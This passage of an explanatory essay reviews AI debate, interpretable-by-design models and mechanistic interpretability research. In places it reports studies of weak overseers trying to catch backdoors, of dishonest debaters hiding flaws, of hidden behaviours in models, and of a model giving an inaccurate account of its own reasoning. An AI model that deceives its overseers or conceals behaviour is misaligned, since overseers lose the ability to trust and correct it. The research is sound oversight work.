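In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the judge a second AI that argues against the first. Suppose the two AIs disagree about the result of a million-step computation, which the judge could never repeat by hand. The judge asks each for the state of the computation halfway through. If they agree on that state, their disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. The judge then repeats the question for that half, and after about twenty rounds the AIs are arguing over a single step, which the judge can check.

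The judge in this example doesn't understand the computation and doesn't need to. In theory, if the debaters were perfect, a judge who can do only quick calculations could use debate to settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and probably much more.

Real arguments rarely divide so neatly. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they couldn't see, while two models that had read the story argued for different answers and quoted from it. People chose correctly 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. The gain was large, but the judges lacked only the text, and a genuine quotation could supply what they needed. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate clearly improved on having the judge answer alone only when the judge lacked access to a text. Results were mixed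 on other tasks, including mathematics.

Results from 2025 are also mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about Covid-19, a subject on which many already held strong opinions. Those who read a debate did about 10% better than those who heard from a single AI adviser. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 5% for sceptics, who most needed the help.

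Joshua Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model, and estimated how often the overseer would win. With a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, at which the stronger player would normally score about 91%, they estimated that the overseer would succeed in 52% of debates but in only 10% of attempts to spot a backdoor hidden in a program. These estimates come from simplified games between language models, so the exact figures matter less than how much they vary from task to task.

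Debate also has a known weakness. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that the honest one may be unable to find, even when the honest one knows the conclusion is wrong. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which the second debater only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true. They proved that the honest debater wins under certain conditions. One is that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in those estimates, and nobody knows how many real arguments meet that condition.

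An AI critic is a simpler form of help. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to find bugs in programs, and it caught more than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. In a 2026 study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models that checked formal program specifications written by other models missed a quarter of the faulty ones. If AI systems write the code, the proof and the specification, and another AI checks the specification, people must again rely on the checker's track record.

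People can sometimes judge work they don't understand, but they need some way to tell good work from bad, such as a result they can observe or a single step they can check. A patient can tell that a headache has gone without knowing any pharmacology, and a debate judge can check one quotation from a book they haven't read. A plan to keep a much more capable AI under control may allow neither check, because waiting for the result might be too dangerous, and experts who disagree about such plans have not managed to reduce their dispute to one step.

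## Whether understandable models perform worse

People who can't check a model's answers might instead ask for a model whose workings they can follow. Whether this demand is reasonable depends on how much accuracy they would lose. If understandable models are as accurate as opaque ones, there is little reason to use opaque ones. But a hospital that insists on understanding its software will misdiagnose more patients if understandable models are much less accurate.

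### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people rarely have to choose between a model that performs well and one they can understand. For decisions such as bail and medical treatment, Rudin wants models that are interpretable by design, meaning that developers constrain them during training so that people can follow how they work. Many researchers instead keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, often a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

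Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely accurate. If the simple model always matched the opaque one, people wouldn't need the opaque one. In practice, the simple model will be wrong about some cases, like the decision tree in Flint's medical example.

Even a close match can mislead, because two models can reach the same answers from different facts. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending, with a formula that included race. They concluded that its scores depended on race even among people of similar age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can imitate a program that doesn't. (A program can still treat black defendants unfairly without using race directly.)

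Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for a photo of a husky, one of the evidence that it is a husky and one of the evidence that it is a flute.

The philosopher Andrés Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, thinks that an explanation can be useful without being entirely faithful. Scientists understand a lot through models they know are false in detail, such as one in which gas molecules take up no space, and Páez argues that people can understand an opaque model through an approximation in the same way. This is a fair defence of explanations that give researchers a general idea of what a model does, but it doesn't help a defendant who wants to know why a court refused bail, because the approximation may be wrong about that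 case.

### Arrests, loans and pneumonia

Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules. A program called CORELS, which Rudin helped develop, searched data from Broward County, Florida, for a short set of rules to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years. The resulting list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that it and the list make similar numbers of mistakes of each kind.

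A long questionnaire also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

But COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, so a simple model that matches it could still be worse than a neural network. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) made a more useful comparison on about 7,000 defendants from the same county. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was correct for 66.8% of them. COMPAS was correct for 65.4%, and a more complex machine learning model that used seven facts about each person was correct for 65.2%. None of these results is impressive, since always predicting "no arrest" would have been correct about 55% of the time.

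Credit scoring gave a similar result. In 2018 the company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would fail to repay a loan, and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could understand directly, and it won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on these data. Both usually classify 70% to 75% of applicants correctly.

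In the 1990s, researchers predicting deaths from pneumonia gave up accuracy for a model they could understand. This was the project in which a model treated asthma as protective. Their neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, the readable formula they preferred, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as at higher risk than a random patient who survived. In 2015, a readable model by Caruana and colleagues scored 0.858 on data from the same project, and a random forest scored 0.846. The earlier loss of accuracy therefore came from the particular readable model the researchers chose, and a better readable model avoided it.

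Rudin thinks that understanding a model can even improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again, a gain that a comparison on fixed data doesn't measure.

All these examples use what Rudin calls structured data with meaningful features. People had done much of the work of understanding before training began. For example, somebody had already decided that the number of earlier offences was worth recording, so the model didn't have to learn the concept of an offence from police reports.

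### Many models that fit equally well

Breiman had warned that many different formulas may fit the same data about equally well, so a readable one can describe the world clearly but falsely. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a death. Rudin uses the same fact to argue for readable models.

The Rashomon set contains every available model whose error is within a small tolerance, such as one percentage point, of the lowest error any of them achieves. Rudin suspects that this set is often large, because different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, tend to perform similarly on the same data. If the set is large and varied, much simpler functions can probably approximate some of its members. A close enough approximation is nearly as accurate, so it belongs to the set too.

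This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Countless settings of a large network's weights can distinguish cats from dogs, yet nobody has found a short list of rules about pixels that does it. The argument is strongest when the outcome depends largely on things that aren't in the data, as future arrests do. The data then contains few patterns that a complex model can use and a simple one can't, so simple models tend to come closest to matching complex ones on problems that no model solves very well.

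Even when a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding to the list. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even on fairly small datasets. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without trying them, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin admits that interpretable models generally take more computing and expertise to build, but thinks a flawed decision about someone's freedom or health is worse. One of her proposals is to forbid opaque models for certain serious decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

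### Simple models that people can't follow

The usual examples of interpretable models are rule lists, decision trees and weighted sums, but these can be very large. Páez quotes the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who pointed out that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Breiman's tree for detecting chlorine, for example, has 1,500 yes-or-no questions.

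Rudin agrees that size matters, citing the psychological finding that people can handle only about seven things at once. But people don't always have to understand the whole model. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if an applicant meets any one of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent missed payment along with a high share of missed payments overall. The full list would fill pages, but a rejected applicant needs to see only the condition that applied. A regulator checking whether the list as a whole is sensible still has to read all of it.

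People may also gain less from a readable model than its designers expect. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output. However, seeing the weights didn't help people make better use of the formula's predictions, and it made them worse at correcting the formula when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

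Unlike these participants, the doctors who recognised the asthma pattern knew the subject and had time to think. The experiment is a good reason to test whether the people who will use a readable model notice its mistakes, instead of assuming that they will.

### Pictures and named concepts

Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that an understandable model is harder to define for images. A rule about single pixels would mean nothing to anyone. Researchers have therefore tried to make part of the network understandable.

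A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes its predictions in two steps. To identify a bird in a picture, it first estimates named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. It then predicts the species from these estimates alone, often with a simple weighted sum. Developers need training pictures labelled with both the concepts and the species. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct it and get a new prediction.

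Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly. A bottleneck model got 80.1% when they trained its two parts together and 76.0% when they trained them separately. On X-rays of arthritic knees, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network. Doctors already grade these X-rays by features such as the narrowing of the joint, so the list of concepts probably left out little that mattered.

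The better of the two bird results may overstate how much people understand. When developers train both parts together, the concept scores can carry extra information. A score of 0.83 for "red wings" instead of 0.81 might help the second part recognise a species for reasons unrelated to wings. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) studied this problem, called concept leakage. Developers can prevent some of it by training the parts separately, but on the bird task this lowered accuracy by another four percentage points.

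Rudin's group built a different kind of network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training data. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. But people may not see the resemblance that the network computes. In a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations of this and other kinds tended to make people trust a network's predictions, even incorrect ones.

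### Language models made mostly of zeros

Developers of language models can constrain the whole network or only its last step. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained the whole network in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI work that produced the small model that closes quotation marks. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so what it does is much easier to trace.

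The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task well. What remained is called a circuit. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit from the full network made it much worse at the task, which showed that the model used the circuit.

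They also understood one model well enough to predict its mistakes in cases they hadn't tried. The model kept track of nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal, and the model did choose the wrong bracket on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Even at the lower figure, a three-week training run would take nearly six years on the same chips. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a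 limit in 2026. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a model as capable as the best ordinary ones.

Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights from one of OpenAI's sparse models and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. They found a reliable rule for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

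### Language models with a readable last step

Constraining only the end of the network reduces performance much less. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built models that form each prediction mainly from a few "prototypes", each representing a cluster of similar passages in the training data. A reader can see which prototypes raised the probability of a predicted word and which passages they represent. These models had between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and they either beat ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average.

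The largest such attempt in 2026 is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as a concept bottleneck with an escape route. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of named concepts chosen from a library of 33,732, u is a weighted sum of concepts that the model learned on its own in training, and ε is the remainder. The score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from these three parts, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much a given concept raised or lowered that score.

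Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with scale, rather than a cost that grew. For the full-size model, they made comparisons with other developers' models of similar size:

| Model | Average on seven tests, before instruction training | Average on six tests, after instruction training |
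|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call Steerling-8B's performance competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is reasonable for the first column, but in the second, Steerling-8B beats only LLaMA2, which dates from 2023, and is about 20 points behind the best three. The models also differ in their training data, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. A comparison with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same computing power, would show this.

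The model is also less understandable than its design suggests. After instruction training, the concept layer accounts for about 89% of the size of the contributions to each word's score, but this figure includes the concepts without names, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. Removing the leftover part from a smaller model lowered its accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short passage from about 36% to 31% (guessing would give 25%), so the researchers decided to keep it.

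The concept layer makes up only about 4% of the model. The rest is a large neural network that identifies which concepts are present, and it is as opaque as any other. A developer can find out that a concept related to medicine made a word more likely, but not why the network classified the passage as medical. Guide Labs left this part of the problem unsolved, which is how it avoided most of the performance loss that OpenAI had.

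## How much of a trained network can be understood

Developers trained nearly all the models in use today without constraining them to be readable, so anyone who wants to understand one has to study it after training. The clearest evidence that such study can explain much of a network comes from networks small enough to study completely. Some people think it never can, because large networks are too complicated to summarise or because they use concepts that people have no words for.

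### Addition on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, the network has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, much as 8 + 6 makes 2 on a 12-hour clock. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised these pairs and got most others wrong, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen.

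The researchers then worked out what it had learned. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a fixed fraction of a full turn, such as 14/113. It then takes four steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)).
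4. It repeats this for several values of w, adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks at the right answer. But with a single value of w, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's 1. The network uses five values of w: 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score above 2.6.

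This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better than the original network. It also did better when they replaced its scores with the formula's, so the unexplained 5% seems to be mostly noise.

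Understanding the network also let the researchers detect progress that testing would have missed. Tests on new pairs showed almost no improvement until accuracy jumped suddenly, when training removed the memorised answers. But by measuring how much the network's answers depended on the five frequencies, the researchers found that the trigonometric method had been developing steadily before the jump.

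So a network can be understandable even though nobody designed it. But mathematicians already understood modular addition completely, which must have made the network's method much easier to recognise.

### Other networks, other methods

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that many similar networks trained on the same kind of task use a different method, based on the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is at 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and 7 and 1 lie on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one such line, so the network can work out the sum from the line. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is too close to the centre to show clearly which line it is on, which is one reason to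 use several values of w.

Changing a network's width, or how strongly it uses attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions), can switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks contain several imperfect copies of the second method. So a designer who has explained one network can't assume the explanation holds for the next, even if the task is the same.

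*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, a whole number below 35 can be worked out from its remainders when divided by 5 and by 7. Similarly, each value of w narrows down the possible answers, and together the values leave only one.

Networks that multiply modulo a prime number looked much harder to explain, because they seemed to use every frequency at once. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. When researchers label the numbers by their exponents, they find that the network uses only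 a few frequencies and multiplies by adding on a clock. A network can therefore look impossible to understand because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms, but they still have to find the right ones.

### Shorter proofs

People who understand how a network works should be able to prove things about it with less effort than trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

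The researchers found that the networks all work in much the same way. Attention gives each number in the list a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest one. The list's order and its final number have little effect on the result.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on a network's accuracy. The table gives four of them, with averages over all the networks.

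| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| How the network divides into parts, and that order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, with a cruder estimate of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on certain related lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original list. This leaves far fewer cases to check. The third proof reduces the number of cases further, because the network gives small numbers so little weight that the proof can treat them all as if they were the most troublesome one.

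The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation isn't quite complete. The parts of a network that it leaves out are small but not zero, and a proof has to assume that they do as much damage as possible. Proofs that used the same strategy with a simplified description of attention generally gave better guarantees for networks that the description fitted more closely.

Small gaps in an explanation can also add up. The researchers simplified each of the four tables of weights that determine attention. The true error was small, but they didn't know how the separate errors would combine. They had to assume the worst combination, and that assumed error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. If so, someone could have a good explanation of how a network works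 and still be unable to prove much about it.

Defenders of verification often treat it as an alternative to understanding, and it is one for networks that take four numbers, because a computer can test every list. But there are more than 10^18 lists of ten numbers, so a proof about a network that takes ten would need a shortcut, and understanding the network is one way to find one. Verification can also measure how good an explanation is. A researcher might think the account of weights and copying fully explains these networks, but the proof guarantees only 70% accuracy for networks that are right almost every time, so either the account or the proof leaves something out.

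These networks have a single layer and do one simple task, and the researchers gained no major new insight into the networks from the proofs. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model.

### What current methods explain in large models

A single neuron in a large network often responds to seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first one's activity using many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features were easy to name, but the description left out a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a language model usually made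 it predict only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used related methods to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how it adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the total at about 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method they had traced. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

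*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens, a more recent method for finding internal activity that a model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens estimates how much a pattern of activity would usually raise the chance of the model producing that word, immediately or later. The words with the highest scores serve as a rough label for the activity. In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Midway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one.

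Activity of this kind accounts for at most 10% of the total variation in the model's internal state. Variation measures how much the activity changes, not how important it is, so this figure isn't the share of the model that people understand. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept, such as soccer, into the part that the lens could describe and everything else. They then swapped each part separately to try to change which item the model said it was thinking of. Swapping the part the lens could describe put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, although this part made up only about 6 or 7% of the representation. Swapping the rest did so in 5%.

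When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens can describe, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. So the lens seems to capture some of what people most want to know. But its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and its basic version can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary.

### The case for single neurons

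In late 2026 several researchers argued that people had given up on interpreting individual neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4%. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

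Cammarata thinks better tools explain part of the difference, and that researchers also misread what they saw. A neuron's jobs can look unrelated when one has grown out of another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

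Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely both in text about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in text about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture of concepts if judged only by its inputs. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

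In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. They had AI agents write the descriptions. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, looks nothing like most random text. In a harder test, they switched off a neuron and replaced its activity with a simulation based on its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage.

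Tigges and colleagues also found that most of the activity in their model hardly matters at any one moment. The model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

This result comes from a single model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models with publicly available weights, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. A person reading one neuron's description every second would need more than three days to get through a single token in the largest model, and would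 still have to work out how those neurons affect one another. These figures are consistent with the warning by Barez and colleagues that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

A small rise in loss can also hide something important. Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, argued that neural networks "leak", because much of their ability depends on many weak connections between parts. Researchers study the strongest connections first, so they can find the most obvious bad behaviour but can't promise anything about the rest. A commenter replied that a behaviour such as deception would need coordination across much of the network, so researchers would probably find it among the strongest parts. Steiner answered that some very important abilities may lower the loss by only a tiny amount, which is a good reason not to treat a 2.9% rise as negligible.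 The weak parts of the modular addition network contained little except noise, but that network was trained on only one task.

Researchers also choose which text to study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work on neurons but asks whether descriptions based on ordinary text will hold in unexpected situations, where people most need them. Distribution shift causes the same problem for testing.

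Even so, neurons are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only asked the model questions might have missed this. However, neurons usually did worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

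### Whether some systems have no shortcut

*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) makes a more general argument that understanding every neuron wouldn't be enough. A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict what it will do any faster than by letting it run. The solar system is reducible, because astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without working through every moment in between. The essay argues that ecosystems and brains are probably irreducible, and that a very capable AI interacting with the world would be too. If so, studying its circuits would not reveal what it will do in a new situation. The essay compares the hope of predicting an AI this way to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion programme that failed to produce an accurate simulation of the brain.

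The argument is plausible for detailed predictions, but a commenter points out that people often need only rough ones. Nobody can say which moves the chess program AlphaZero will play without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Insertion sort is an even clearer example. Anyone who understands the method knows that the list it returns will be in order, even though they can't say what that list will be without doing the sorting. The essay's author accepts that rough predictions are possible but expects them to be quite limited.

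The rough questions people care about may not have easy answers. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no method can decide for every program whether its outputs have a given property, unless the answer is the same for all programs. People can still answer the question for particular programs, such as insertion sort. Programmers make this easier by writing programs they can reason about, but training doesn't favour networks of this kind. Irreducibility therefore doesn't make opacity inevitable, as the modular addition network shows. Researchers have to study a large model to find out how much of its behaviour remains unpredictable.

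### Concepts that people have no words for

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that if a model has concepts that people lack, every explanation in ordinary language will be somewhat wrong. They propose inventing new words. In experiments, they taught a language model new words for properties such as the length of its answers, then used the words to control those properties. This shows that a person and a model can share a new word, but people already understood these concepts, so the experiments don't answer the harder question of whether people can learn a concept that only a machine has.

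Lisa Schut and colleagues studied this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero had learned chess only by playing against itself and was stronger than any person. The researchers looked for patterns that distinguished its internal activity along the lines of play it preferred from its activity along the lines it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions with the same concept. They also discarded concepts that were already common in human games.

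Four top grandmasters then each tried a set of puzzles based on several of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved without being given a name or definition for what they were learning. Lacking a word for a concept is therefore not always a barrier, because people can learn the concept from examples, as children learn most of theirs. The players could also apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen, which is part of grasping a concept.

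The study was small, though. Each player attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's improvement was one more correct answer. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers had also selected concepts that a weaker program could learn, and the players were among the best in the world. The results show that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but not what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable or whether an ordinary player could learn any of it.

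Evidence from Go suggests that this kind of learning can spread. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it improved after AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also began to try more new moves. They may have memorised some of these from programs without understanding them, and the study can't fully separate memorisation from understanding.

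Chess endings suggest that people may come to understand only part of what a trained network does. Grandmasters have learned some useful rules from the programs that play these endings perfectly, but after decades they still can't explain the longest wins.

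## What interpretability research should aim for

If people can explain only part of what a network does, researchers have to choose which part. That choice depends on what the explanation is for, and each of the four views about designers suggests a different purpose.

| View | Research aim | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Designers must understand what they build | Explain the whole network | The explanation predicts what the network does in new situations and leaves out nothing important |
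| Demonstrated reliability is enough | Find anything that helps with a safety task | The method prevents more failures than simpler ones do |
| Checking a solution can replace grasping it | Find explanations that shorten proofs about networks | A proof covers more cases than a computer could try |
| A solution nobody understands is unfinished | Learn what the network knows | People can use the knowledge without the network |

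In 2025 and 2026 researchers argued mostly about the first two aims. Some also wanted to study something other than neurons and circuits, such as broad patterns of activity, or structures that nobody can put into words.

### Explaining the whole network

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has long thought that researchers could explain a whole network with enough work. Evan Hubinger describes this position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post he wrote after long discussions with Olah. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions, and Olah hoped to do the reverse with a network. The resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would match the network and people could understand it.

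Researchers could then inspect a model before releasing it, and train another if it had learned the wrong thing. They could also improve models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah thought that even partial understanding would change what designers worry about. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not notice that nobody has analysed the structure, but once they have seen such an analysis, they will want one for the next bridge.

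Olah also imagined using networks as microscopes. Scientists would train a network to predict some data, look inside to find out what it had learned, and decide for themselves what to do with the knowledge. A linguist could study Google Translate this way to learn the facts about language that it relies on, instead of only getting translations. People who think an unexplained solution is unfinished should want this from interpretability, and the experiment in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero was a small step towards it. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI systems that act for themselves.

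To measure progress, his team used an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

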